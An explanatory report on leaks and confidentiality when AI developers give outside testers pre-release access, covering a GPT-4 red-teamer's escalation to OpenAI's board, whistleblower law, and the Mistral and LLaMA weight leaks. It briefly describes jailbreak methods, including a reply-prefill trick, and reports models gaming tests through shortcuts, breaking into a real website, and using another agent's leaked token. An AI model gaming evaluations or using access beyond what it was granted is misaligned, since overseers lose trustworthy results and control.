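# Leaks and Confidentiality When AI Developers Use Outside Testers Before Release

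## What outside testers receive and how it can leak

Companies that build large AI models usually let some outside testers try a new model before the public can. An outside tester is a person or organisation, not employed by the developer, that gets access to a model or its materials to test it. A pre-release model is a model or version the developer has not yet released to the public. Much of the work is red-teaming, which means trying to make a model misbehave or show dangerous abilities so that the developer learns of the problem first. For this, testers need things the developer would otherwise keep private, and any of these things can leak.

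### Who tests, and why

Staff who built a model tend to look for the problems they already expect. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes outside assessment as protection against blind spots and self-confirmation. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) argue that better access reduces both false negatives, where testers miss a dangerous ability, and false positives, where they overestimate an ability.

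An evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 shows the second kind of error. METR, a non-profit that measures how long a task an AI system can complete, first estimated that the model could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that the model had gained some of its score by using shortcuts in the tests. Without those runs, the estimate fell to about 6 hours, according to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026).

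Some outside testers are individual experts who probe a model in their own field. OpenAI has a Red Teaming Network for them, and in *Early access for safety testing* it invited safety researchers to apply for early access to its next models. Anthropic used teams of experts in a biology trial of its model Claude Mythos 5.2. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the finding that 13 of the 16 participants in an exercise on bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria, said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model.

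Evaluation institutes such as METR and Apollo Research test models as their main work. Governments have their own bodies, chiefly Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and, in the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). UK AISI has red-teamed OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in an ongoing project not tied to any one launch. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), CAISI and UK AISI have had deeper access than most, but outsiders have rarely seen a model more than a few weeks before launch. Some developers, including Google DeepMind, do not usually name their outside testers.

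The developer decides all of this, even when the tester is a government body. In September 2026 Anthropic left UK AISI out of the pre-release testing of Claude Mythos 5.1 while giving access to similar American organisations, according to a *Financial Times* report summarised in Kelly (2026), *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The institute was testing Anthropic's models again by November, as Mowshowitz lists a section on its tests in Anthropic's safety report on Mythos 5.2.

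Other outsiders come in for security or commercial reasons. A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay anyone who reports a security flaw, and OpenAI (2025) runs one to help protect its training systems and algorithmic secrets. Early customers try a model on their own work. Developers may limit direct access to their riskiest models to vetted users even after launch, as Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) specifies for Mythos 5.1. Similarly, OpenAI planned to give trusted testers first access to the strongest hacking abilities of its model Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

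Data vendors are companies that supply people to write, label or rate material used to train and test models. They hold the same sort of confidential material as outside testers, often for several developers at once, although much of their work is not strictly testing.

### Five things that can leak

| What leaks | Who is harmed | Can anyone undo the leak? |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The developer, and anyone whom a misused copy injures | No. Every copy goes on working |
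| API access | The developer, and the targets of any misuse | Largely. The developer can revoke access, but cannot take back answers already given |
| Findings | The developer, and the public if a finding helps attackers | No. A repair can make a finding less useful, but nobody can recall it |
| Client documents | The developer, and sometimes workers named in them | No, although plans and project names go out of date |
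| The tester's secret questions | The tester, and everyone who relies on the scores | No. The tester has to write new ones |

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a copy can run the model without the developer and can retrain it to stop refusing harmful requests. Few testers receive the weights. Most have API access, so they use the model over the internet while the weights stay on the developer's servers. OpenAI deploys its models this way because controlling access lets it enforce its policies.

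An approved tester usually connects with an access token, a secret string that identifies requests as coming from an approved user. Cancelling the token ends the access. A leak of API access is therefore the easiest of the five to recover from, but someone could still misuse the token before the developer cancels it. Testers often work with a "helpful-only" model, a version that answers any request, including harmful ones. Charnock and colleagues point out that a malicious evaluator could use it to help with a cyberattack. At some access levels, the server also returns the probabilities that the model assigned to possible words. A skilled user can work out details of the model's size and design from these probabilities, and will still know them after the token stops working.

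Findings are the working jailbreaks (inputs that get a model past its safeguards), capability results and transcripts that a test produces. In tests of GPT-5.5, UK AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak, a single attack pattern that drew forbidden hacking content from the model across the malicious requests OpenAI had supplied. A developer can try to block such a pattern once it knows about it, but until then a leaked description is about as useful to an attacker as the tester's own access. OpenAI's contracts reflect this risk by treating an unreleased model's outputs, and anything the tester created or discovered by using it, as confidential.

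Client documents are the instructions, prompts and project names that a developer gives to a vendor. A competitor who obtains them can learn what the developer is working on and what it regards as a good answer. Developers guard this information closely. For example, Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, part of an index that grades AI companies on openness, scored OpenAI zero on the instructions behind its human-made training data because the company had disclosed none.

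The last item, the test questions and their answers, belongs to the tester and can leak to the developer. If either gets into a model's training data, the model may score well from memory. OpenAI calls this contamination and advises evaluators to prefer private or newly written tasks. But a tester who sends secret questions to a model on the developer's servers reveals them to the developer. One partial remedy is zero data retention, under which the developer does not store what the tester sends; OpenAI has offered it to some assessors. This kind of leak is hard to notice because readers may mistake the higher scores for progress.

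### When the finding is as sensitive as the model

The harm from a finding can extend far beyond the model being tested. Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement on December 5, 2026, that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies saw no immediate threat to the public, and the newer US standards for post-quantum cryptography, designed to withstand quantum computers, do not share the flaws. Even so, the companies told the US government, restricted access to the findings, and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

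The labs did this testing themselves, but it shows what an outside tester could end up holding. Someone who stole the model would still have to search for the weaknesses, but the researchers' notes would let them skip that search. Revoking access afterwards would not help. Everyone who relies on the old cryptography has to replace it, which is slow. Even Anthropic and OpenAI, which are hurrying, expect to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027.

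Not every finding of this type needs such secrecy. In July 2026 Anthropic publicly described two attacks that its researchers had found with an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview. One weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and the other applies to a shortened version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither affects systems in use. The sensitivity of a finding therefore depends on what it could break. A tester may not be able to judge that alone, and nobody knows it when the contract is signed.

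A leaked test result can matter even without the method behind it. On August 6, 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in Astra, which was still unreleased. It chose to make this public the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). If a tester had disclosed it first, OpenAI would have lost control over the timing and wording, and perhaps the chance to warn those most exposed.

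### Four ways out

Some testers leak information on purpose. They may want to protest, warn the public or get credit for a discovery. They may also share their access, as when artists with early access to OpenAI's video generator Sora opened it to everyone. The usual safeguard is a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract that forbids a tester to reveal specified information. An NDA gives testers a reason not to leak deliberately, but it doesn't prevent theft or carelessness.

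Careless failures range from documents that anyone with the link can open, as at the data vendor Scale AI, to badly configured test systems. Irregular, a security firm that tests models for several developers, ran hacking exercises that should have had no connection to the internet, but OpenAI (2026) reported in August that a configuration error had connected them. The invented target in one exercise had the same name as a real website, and the model broke into the real one. No secret got out, only the model's activity, but confidential files are no safer in an environment whose isolation has failed. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, dates the incidents to May, but OpenAI did not hear from Irregular until July 29, and a developer cannot cancel access over a fault it does not know about.

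Information can also leak through carelessness that involves no computer fault and that no audit log would show. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators who review models for several companies may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another.

Outsiders can also steal material from testers, though this is harder to illustrate with an example. OpenAI protects its own secrets with strict access controls and pays specialists to try to break in. A single expert with a laptop is unlikely to have comparable protection, so a thief could take the tester's copy of a transcript instead of breaking through the developer's defences.

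The remaining route is shared credentials. A tester may lend a colleague a login or leave a token where others can find it, and the server will treat their requests as legitimate. Something similar happened during a UK AISI test in July 2026. According to OpenAI, its model GPT-5.6 Sol found and used a token that an AI agent from another lab had left in public view. The token gave access to an account on GitHub, a site where programmers store code, rather than to an unreleased model, but either kind of token works for anyone who holds it.

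### More testers, more places to leak from

Charnock and colleagues think an evaluator is unlikely to leak proprietary information, and they expect that technical, legal and physical safeguards can contain most of the risk. That may well be right for any one evaluator, but the risk is greater for a developer that uses dozens. Each added tester may find more faults but is also another possible source of leaks.

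Suppose a developer uses 50 testers, each with a 1% chance of leaking. If the testers are independent of one another, the chance that none of them leaks is 0.99^50, or about 61%, so the chance of at least one leak is about 39%. With 10 testers, it would be about 10%.

The benefit of each added tester can shrink faster than the added risk of a leak. Suppose each tester also has a 5% chance of noticing a particular fault. The first tester then adds 5 percentage points to the chance of catching it and 1 point to the chance of a leak, while the fiftieth adds only 0.4 points to the chance of catching it and 0.6 to the chance of a leak. This suggests that a fiftieth tester of the same kind brings less benefit relative to the risk than the first. Fifty testers may still not be too many, since a missed danger may do far more harm than a leak, and a tester from a new field may catch faults that the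 other 49 would never have seen.

The 1% and 5% figures are illustrative, not measured rates. The calculation also assumes that leaks at different testers are independent, which there is reason to doubt. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) observes that the ability to run rigorous outside evaluations is concentrated in a handful of well-resourced organisations, so different developers often depend on the same few. Constantin reports that Irregular has confirmed that the breaches OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google disclosed separately were all part of one issue in its tests. In the extreme case, if all 50 testers kept their material on one system with a 1% chance of failure, the chance of a leak would drop from 39% to 1%, but that one leak would expose the work of all 50.

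## The GPT-4 tester who took his concerns to OpenAI's board

In autumn 2022 OpenAI dropped an outside tester, Nathan Labenz, from its red team for the unreleased GPT-4 because he had talked about the model to people outside the company. He says he had published nothing and spoken to no journalist. He was trying to report a safety problem and knew of no approved way to raise it beyond the team that ran the tests.

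Labenz told the story in *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?* in November 2023, days after OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive. He doubts that his complaint a year earlier caused the dismissal. He gave more detail in a podcast episode that 80,000 Hours later rebroadcast in part. OpenAI does not appear to have given its own version in public, so its side comes only from remarks that Labenz attributes to its staff. He admits that his memory of the most important conversation may have changed with retelling.

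### What Labenz found

Labenz's company, Waymark, was an OpenAI customer that built products on its models and was known for giving useful feedback. In August 2022, three months before ChatGPT's release, OpenAI gave Waymark a private preview of its next model. In a follow-up interview, OpenAI's staff asked whether the model might be useful in office work, and Labenz replied that he already preferred it to seeing a doctor. He thought the company was underestimating the model and asked whether there was a safety review he could join. OpenAI invited him to join the red team.

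He put his other work aside and tested the model for two months, about 80 hours a week. He took no payment, though he later heard that other testers were getting $100 an hour.

The first version was "helpful-only". When Labenz posed as a radical who wanted to slow AI down, it suggested assassinating leading figures in the field and named some. OpenAI assured him that it would not release the model in that state. A later version worried him more, because OpenAI said it would refuse requests in every unsafe category. It refused when he asked how to kill as many people as possible, but it answered when he asked again and wrote the first few words of its reply himself, as if it had already agreed. OpenAI's staff told him they could not reproduce the failure, although he says almost every simple trick he tried had worked.

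Labenz still supported the launch. He judged that GPT-4 matched experts on many routine tasks but was too weak to help anyone cause a catastrophe. He worried about the next model, because the models' abilities seemed to be growing much faster than OpenAI's control over them.

Labenz also thought poorly of the testing. Perhaps half of the roughly 30 testers were active, and few knew how to get good results from a language model. One reported no improvement over GPT-3, which Labenz attributed to bad prompting. OpenAI gave little guidance and told the testers not to run benchmarks, the standard tests used to compare models. Labenz got around that rule by entering benchmark questions by hand.

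Another member of the red team found the model less compliant, telling the Financial Times (2023) that it resisted repeated attempts to make it recommend conversion therapy, even when the tester pretended to be religious. The two testers may have been using different versions. Labenz later concluded that he had seen only a small part of OpenAI's work, since researchers at Microsoft were studying GPT-4 separately.

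### From the red team to the board

Labenz asked the staff who ran the red team what conditions the model had to meet before launch and how they planned to control more powerful models. They said they had a plan but could not tell him about it. He answered that this put him in an uncomfortable position and that he might have to tell someone else. As he remembers it, they neither agreed nor told him not to.

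He then consulted a few friends in AI safety research. They had heard rumours about GPT-4 but no credible summary of what it could do, and he gave them one. They advised him to stay within the organisation and approach the board of the non-profit that governed OpenAI, whose members they trusted to take safety seriously. They also put him in touch with a board member.

That board member had seen a demonstration of GPT-4 but had never used it. Labenz, who had been using it for two months, was astonished. He urged the board member to try the model and find out whether OpenAI's safeguards were keeping up, and the board member promised to look into it.

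Meanwhile another red-team member, whom Labenz had also consulted, told OpenAI what he was doing. Labenz thinks this person feared that any news of such a powerful model would speed up the race to build more of them. OpenAI's staff called Labenz to a video meeting, said they had heard he was talking to people outside the company, and removed him from the project. The board member then wrote that he had been guilty of "indiscretions" and that she would pursue the matter internally.

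OpenAI told Labenz that it had removed him over his conversations with outsiders. But in 2025, introducing "The AI Whistleblower Initiative", an episode of his podcast *The Cognitive Revolution*, he said that OpenAI had dismissed him for going to the board. The difference matters because a developer has a good case for removing a tester who describes a secret model to outsiders, but a much weaker one for removing a tester who speaks to its own directors.

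Labenz considered going to the press or to a member of Congress, but decided to wait. Within weeks OpenAI launched ChatGPT on a weaker model, GPT-3.5. ChatGPT's safeguards were far from perfect but much better than those he had tested, and he wrote to the team to say so. In a later message he warned that showing testers alarming behaviour without telling them about the plan to fix it would radicalise some of them. OpenAI replied privately that it had learned a lot from the first round and would do some things differently.

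By the time he went public, Labenz credited OpenAI with serious safety work, but he complained that one of his original test prompts had worked on every version of GPT-4 until that month. The prompt openly told the model to trick someone into revealing personal information. He had kept quiet partly to avoid publicising a criminal use and partly because he feared damaging his relationship with OpenAI, which featured Waymark on its website.

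### Two reasonable complaints

OpenAI could not keep the programme confidential if testers chose their own confidants. Labenz picked people he considered trustworthy, but OpenAI could not vet them. The information he shared was also valuable, because a reliable report in autumn 2022 that GPT-4 was close to expert level on routine tasks would have interested OpenAI's competitors. If all 30 testers had consulted three friends each, another 90 people would have known.

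On the other hand, a tester who may speak only to the team under test has no one else to tell if that team does not act. Labenz had reported the failures and asked about the plan, which the team would not discuss. When he reached a director, she checked his story with the same team, which, according to Labenz, told her not to trust him. He may have been wrong about the danger, but the people who judged whether to listen to him had a stake in the answer.

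Secrecy also did OpenAI some harm here. Labenz came to believe that the company had a better plan than he could see at the time. If the staff had told him even the outline of that plan, he might never have gone to his friends.

The two complaints can be reconciled. Labenz needed someone with authority over the red team's managers and advice on whether his concern was serious. A developer could offer both, while sharing confidential information with few additional people, by giving every tester the names of a director and an independent adviser who has signed the same NDA. Labenz also wants evaluation organisations to write protections into their contracts, and governments to establish that developers cannot cut testers off for reporting concerns. Such a rule would have to distinguish the report from the way the tester made it, or a developer could not remove anyone who had both raised a concern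 and leaked.

In late 2024 the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a non-profit in Berlin, launched Third Opinion, a service that lets people inside AI projects put questions to outside experts anonymously and without revealing confidential information. The service seems to be needed, since about half of the AI company insiders who answered the initiative's survey doubted they could tell whether something they had seen was a serious cause for concern. Third Opinion would have solved only part of Labenz's problem, because his friends' advice depended on knowing how capable the model was.

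### The 2024 complaint about OpenAI's staff agreements

OpenAI's confidentiality terms became a public controversy in May 2024, but the dispute concerned employees, not outside testers. On his blog, the programmer Simon Willison quotes the journalist Kelsey Piper, who had seen the agreement that OpenAI gave to departing staff. It barred them for life from criticising the company or acknowledging that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned, which was likely worth millions of dollars.

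OpenAI responded that it had never taken away anyone's vested equity and never would. According to Windows Central, it also said it would remove the non-disparagement clauses from its standard departure papers and release former employees from existing ones.

In July whistleblowers asked the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, to investigate OpenAI's non-disclosure agreements. Reuters' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate alleged restrictive non-disclosure agreements* (2024) reports that they accused OpenAI of making employees sign away federal whistleblower rights, and asked the SEC to examine the old agreements and check whether the company's reforms went far enough. Senator Chuck Grassley (2024) wrote to Altman about the complaint on August 1, saying he was concerned that the agreements might be stifling reports to regulators. OpenAI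 has since published its internal policy for staff who want to raise concerns. In August 2025 Labenz said that no other leading AI developer had done so.

An agreement can silence people even if no court would enforce it. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) points out that an employee who is unsure of the law, or cannot face a lawsuit, may decide not to report. SEC Rule 21F-17 addresses this by forbidding companies to impede communications with the SEC, whether or not they succeed in stopping anyone. An outside tester with an NDA can have the same doubts, and the United States has less law to settle them for testers than for employees.

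### What the law offers a tester

Three measures deal with people who report dangers from advanced AI, although one of them is only a bill.

| Measure | Who has protection | For reporting what | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law's transparency rules | The state Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior, or another such employee with power to investigate |
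| EU whistleblowing directive, applied to the AI Act since August 2, 2026 | Employees, contractors, suppliers, job applicants and former workers | Breaches of the AI Act | The organisation itself or the authorities; the public in some situations |
| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act, not yet passed | Current and former employees and independent contractors | Breaches of federal law involving AI, failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger, or security lapses that could let someone steal advanced AI | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, a supervisor, or a colleague with power to act |

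Under SB 53, a concern like Labenz's would have reached the board without help from friends if he had been an employee. The law's text, reproduced in the AGORA database of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires large developers to give safety staff an anonymous internal channel for reporting catastrophic risks. The developer must give the person who made the report monthly updates and share reports with its officers and directors at least once a quarter.

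But the law protects only employees. Its ban on contracts that prevent reporting covers only the same safety staff, so it does not affect an outside tester's NDA. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, a legal analysis, finds no protection for contractors or evaluation providers, even though developers often rely on contractors for red-teaming. California's general whistleblower law also covers only employees, though a contractor who had long worked full-time for one developer could perhaps persuade a court that they were really an employee. New York's general whistleblower law does cover contractors.

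The subject matter is narrow as well. A risk is "catastrophic" only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. The risk must also involve a model giving expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. LawAI worries that people will stay silent because nobody can calculate such a risk with confidence.

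A breach of the transparency rules is easier to identify, but testers usually work too early to see one. Developers must publish their report on a model's risks by the time they deploy it, and under SB 53, giving a model to outsiders mainly for evaluation does not count as deployment. A tester may therefore know of a danger weeks before the developer has to describe it in that report.

European law protects a wider range of people who report. Koivula and Koch's guide to the directive lists contractors and suppliers among those protected, so an outside tester is much more likely to qualify. The EU's AI Office also runs an online reporting tool for people with a professional connection to companies that provide general-purpose models. According to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, they can stay anonymous even while answering follow-up questions.

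eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* explains that until August 2, 2026, people who used the tool to report breaches of the AI Act had to rely mainly on confidentiality, because the directive's protection against retaliation did not automatically apply. It does now. The authorities have three months to say what they have done about a report, or six in exceptional cases, which is slow for a tester who has seen a model only a few weeks before launch. The report must also concern a breach of EU law, so a danger that the AI Act permits may fall outside it.

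The American bill would help independent contractors most directly. The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would prevent any contract from waiving the rights it creates, so a developer could not use an NDA to take them away. A contractor who suffered retaliation could get the work back, with double the lost pay. Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025 with support from both parties. It went to a Senate committee the same day, and LegisLetter's tracking page, *S. 1792*, showed no further action by June 2026. If the bill does not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

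Even if it passed, the bill might not cover a volunteer like Labenz. It defines an employer as someone who pays for a person's work, and OpenAI paid him nothing. He also had no lost wages to recover, so double back pay would have given him nothing.

Staff of evaluation organisations have a different problem because they work for the evaluator, not for the developer whose conduct they want to report. Gitau and colleagues conclude that the bill leaves them out, and propose covering anyone who has access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement. Such an extension has precedents in US law, which already protects federal contractors' employees who report wrongdoing. The Supreme Court has also held that a law protecting people who report fraud at public companies covers employees of those companies' contractors.

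### A contractor in California

Suppose a virologist in California tests a pre-release model for ten days as a paid independent contractor, under an NDA. She finds that it gives expert-level help with making a dangerous virus, and concludes that releasing it could lead to far more than 50 deaths. Nobody has been harmed yet. The developer has not told any authority about the problem, and its testing team says the launch will go ahead.

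She can presumably report to the testing team under her contract. If she writes to a director instead, SB 53 does not stop the developer from ending her work, although it would protect an employee in a safety role who sent a similar letter to a superior. She is also free to write to the state Attorney General, but SB 53 would not protect her then either, because its protection is for employees.

SB 53 requires California's Office of Emergency Services to let any member of the public report a "critical safety incident", but her discovery probably doesn't qualify. The definition generally requires harm that has already happened. It makes an exception for a model that deceives its developer to escape control or monitoring in a way that clearly raises catastrophic risk, but not if the deception happens in a test designed to provoke it. Even if her discovery did qualify, the office could choose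 whether to review her report, and the law would not protect her for sending it.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill that has not become law, would protect her if she reported to a regulator or a member of Congress, because the developer pays her. She might also be able to go to the SEC if the developer had misled investors about the risk. The AI Whistleblower Initiative says that US insiders may qualify for SEC protection but should consult a lawyer.

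If the developer also offers its models in Europe, she could report anonymously through the AI Office's tool. Anonymity may be her best protection, because European authorities would struggle to prevent retaliation in California. Digital Watch's *EU unveils AI whistleblower tool* describes the same problem in reverse, where American regulators accept tips from abroad but have little power to protect the people who send them.

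Going to the press would be the riskiest choice. SB 53 does not explicitly protect public disclosure even when danger is imminent, and the federal bill doesn't mention it. The developer might lose a lawsuit over the NDA, since a court may refuse to enforce a contract that would hide a grave danger. But she would learn how a court would rule only after the developer had sued her, so she would be wise to see her own lawyer before she contacts anyone else.

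If she were employed by an evaluation firm, California's general whistleblower law might stop the firm from punishing her for reporting illegal conduct to the authorities. But it would not stop the developer from taking its next model to a different firm, so her employer would still have a reason to want her to keep quiet.

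## The Mistral model leaked by an early-access customer

In January 2024, a model built by the Paris AI company Mistral leaked when an employee of one of its early-access customers posted the weights online, where anyone could download them. Nathan Labenz could only describe GPT-4 to outsiders, because that model stayed on OpenAI's servers. The weights of Meta's LLaMA had leaked in a similar way a year earlier, spreading online days after the company began sending them to approved researchers.

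### How "miqu" appeared

Around January 28, 2024, a user named "Miqu Dev" posted a model called miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. The same day, an anonymous user, possibly the same person, posted a link to it on the message board 4chan, according to VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model nearing GPT-4*. The "70b" refers to the model's roughly 70 billion weights.

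The poster did not say who had made the model. The note with the files, miqudev's *miqu 70b*, described it only as the "first model in the potential series", but gave its prompt format as Mistral's. A prompt format is the set of markers that show where a user's request begins and ends. The name was another clue. Maxime Labonne, a machine-learning scientist at JP Morgan, wondered whether "miqu" stood for "MIstral QUantized". Quantising a model means storing each weight with less precision, so that the model fits on a smaller computer.

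Users also noticed how good the model was. The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reports that in most early tests it matched or beat Mixtral, the best model Mistral had released openly. In some tests it also beat Mistral Medium, which customers could use only through Mistral's servers, and on one benchmark it was second only to GPT-4. None of this proved where the model came from, since anyone can train a model to use Mistral's format.

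Some people thought Mistral had leaked the model on purpose, since the company liked unusual launches. It had first released Mixtral as an 87 GB torrent, a file-sharing download, and published a full description only three days later, as Willison recounts in *Mixtral of experts*.

Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed the leak in a post on X, which Slashdot's *Mistral Confirms New Open Source AI Model Nearing GPT-4 Performance* (2024) reported on January 31. He blamed an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer, without naming either. He said the leaked model was an old one and the copy was quantised and watermarked. To start work quickly with a few selected customers, Mistral had built the model by retraining Llama 2, Meta's publicly released model, as soon as it had access to its whole computing cluster.

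Mensch also said that the main training had finished on the day Mistral released its first model, Mistral 7B. Mistral's list of key dates puts that release on September 27, 2023, so the model was about four months old when it leaked. He said Mistral had distributed it "quite openly", presumably meaning among customers, since the people who downloaded miqu knew of no public release.

miqudev's page *miqu-1-70b* offered three compressed versions, of 25.5, 41.4 and 48.8 GB. At the usual 16 bits per weight, a model with 70 billion weights takes up about 140 GB. The largest leaked file therefore kept about 5.6 bits per weight and the smallest about 2.9. Mensch did not say whether Mistral or the leaker had done the compressing.

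Mistral does not seem to have tried to get the files removed. Instead, Mensch suggested an edit to the model's Hugging Face page under the title "Might consider attribution", and miqudev accepted it. The page was still online about a year later. On February 26, 2024, four weeks after the leak, Mistral launched a stronger model, Mistral Large. The company could joke about the leak because the leaked model was a stopgap it was about to replace. A developer whose newest model had leaked before launch would have lost much more.

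### Meta's LLaMA, a year earlier

Meta announced LLaMA on February 24, 2023, in four sizes, from 7 billion to 65 billion weights. According to Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), the company would consider applications case by case from academics, industry research laboratories, and people in government and civil society. Approved applicants could download the weights under a licence for noncommercial research only.

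Meta gave the recipients the weights for their own research, although it hoped they would find ways to reduce problems such as bias and false statements. Neither they nor Mistral's customer had been hired to test a model before launch. But both companies took the same risk as a developer that sends weights to a tester, since they relied on each recipient to keep the files private.

On Friday, March 3, a week after the announcement, someone posted a link to the weights on 4chan. CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* describes how copies soon spread by torrent and one user asked Meta, on its GitHub page, to add the torrent link to the official instructions. Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online* reports that the researcher Matthew Di Ferrante compared the leaked files with the copy Meta had distributed and found them identical.

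Meta did not deny the leak. In a statement quoted in Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, it acknowledged that some people had tried to get around the approval process but defended its release strategy as a balance between "responsibility and openness". Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution told CyberScoop that Meta had ended up "in the worst place of all". Most of the public still could not easily use the model, while any malicious person who looked for it could get it.

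Meta also tried to have copies taken down. One target was a program by the engineer Shawn Presser that downloaded LLaMA automatically. Meta had shut off the program's download link within hours, but Presser had already copied the files and pointed the program to his copy. On March 20 a firm acting for Meta (2023) sent GitHub a copyright notice against the program. GitHub applied the notice to 403 repositories, made up of the original and other users' copies of it, but could not remove the torrents.

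In June, US Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, who led the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023), wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and gave him nine days to answer. They asked how many researchers Meta had approved, how it had vetted them, and what it had done to stop them from passing the model on. They also asked whether Meta had considered keeping the weights and offering access through an API, or letting researchers run the model in a restricted environment that Meta controlled.

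The senators accepted that open models help outsiders find and fix flaws, but they complained that Meta should have known LLaMA would spread and seemed not to have seriously assessed the consequences. The examples of misuse in their letter were fairly mild, such as automated conversations on the dating app Tinder, and they admitted that the full extent was still unknown. Their criticism of the leak itself was stronger, because Meta had invited applications from around the world and a single recipient who broke the rules was enough to defeat the approval process.

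Mistral was more selective, working with only a few customers it had chosen itself, but its model leaked too. A short list reduces the number of organisations that might leak, but each may have many employees who can open the files.

### Why nobody can take the weights back

A developer can revoke API access but not a leaked copy of the weights. The developer cannot see who is using the copy or for what, and the copy will lack any safeguards added later.

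Takedown notices can get a file removed from a website, but a torrent has no central server to shut down. Each person who downloads the file also sends pieces of it to others, so it stays available as long as someone keeps sharing a complete copy. Even if every public copy disappeared, anyone who had saved the file could post it again.

People also build new models from leaked ones. Within days of the miqu leak, another user posted an uncompressed version, which was easier for hobbyists to build on, though it could not restore the precision lost in compression. As the user wolfram explains in *miqu-1-103b-GGUF*, one of the resulting models was made by stacking three overlapping blocks of miqu's layers, the successive stages of calculation in a model. The new model had 120 layers, compared with miqu's 80, and was still available in August 2026, more than two and a half years after the leak.

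wolfram's page warns that the model contains leaked weights and that nobody should use it, then drops the warning as a joke. It argues that a machine produced the weights, so nobody owns the copyright and nobody can restrict their use. Meta took the opposite view in its notice to GitHub. If wolfram is right, a developer would have to rely mainly on its contract with the recipient, and that contract does not bind the strangers who download the files afterwards.

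A leaked model loses commercial value as better ones appear. wolfram's version had 28 downloads in the month before August 2026, though it was only one of several models derived from miqu. The danger may last longer, because a model that can help someone make a biological weapon can still do so after its maker has released a better one.

### Why customers want their own copy

Customers have good reasons to ask for a model's weights, even though a developer that hands them over risks a leak. A hospital may not want to send patient records to another company's servers, and a factory may need a model that works without an internet connection. A customer with its own copy can also keep using the same version after the developer has changed or withdrawn it.

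Mensch has made this a business argument, warning in 2026 that providers of closed models gain "immense leverage" over the companies that depend on them. The Next Web's *Mistral CEO warns closed AI models give providers ‘immense leverage’* points out that the warning is also a sales pitch for Mistral's own products, though that does not make it wrong.

Mistral continued the practice after the leak. When it launched Mistral Medium 3 in May 2025, it did not release the weights to the public but let customers run the model on their own machines with four or more GPUs (Willison, 2025, *Medium is the new large*). Mistral apparently decided that the business was worth the risk of another leak.

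An outside tester usually has less reason than a customer to receive a copy of the model's weights, because it needs the model for only a few weeks and there are ways to test weights without receiving them. If a developer hands them over anyway, it can at least try to make each copy traceable.

### How a fingerprint traces a copy

A fingerprint is a hidden mark, different in each recipient's copy, that shows whose copy leaked. Using one takes three steps:

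1. Before sending out the files, the developer picks places where it can make a small change without affecting how the model works. Each place can take one of two forms, which stand for 0 and 1. The developer gives every recipient a different string of 0s and 1s, makes the changes that spell it out, and keeps a private list of who received which string.
2. When a copy turns up online, the developer examines the same places and reads the string back.
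3. The developer looks the string up in its list to find the recipient.

Telling recipients apart takes very few marks if each recipient acts alone. Eight places with two possible forms each allow 2^8, or 256, different strings, enough for 256 recipients.

But this scheme fails if two recipients compare their copies. Suppose one has the string 10110100 and the other has 10010110. Their files differ in the third and seventh places, so they know where two of the marks are. They can choose either form in each of these places and produce a copy with the string 10110110, which neither of them received. If the developer has used all 256 strings, this one belongs to somebody else, and the developer would accuse that innocent recipient instead of the two leakers.

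### Codes that withstand collusion

The two leakers in this example could not find the six places where their copies agreed. A developer can exploit this with a longer code. If there are thousands of marks, a blended copy will still measurably resemble the leakers' strings more than anyone else's.

The mathematician Gábor Tardos devised a code of this kind, which Blayer and Tassa describe in *Improved Versions of Tardos’ Fingerprinting Scheme*. For each place, the developer secretly draws a probability at random, then gives each recipient a 1 there with that probability and a 0 otherwise. The share of recipients with a 1 therefore varies from almost none to nearly all, depending on the place.

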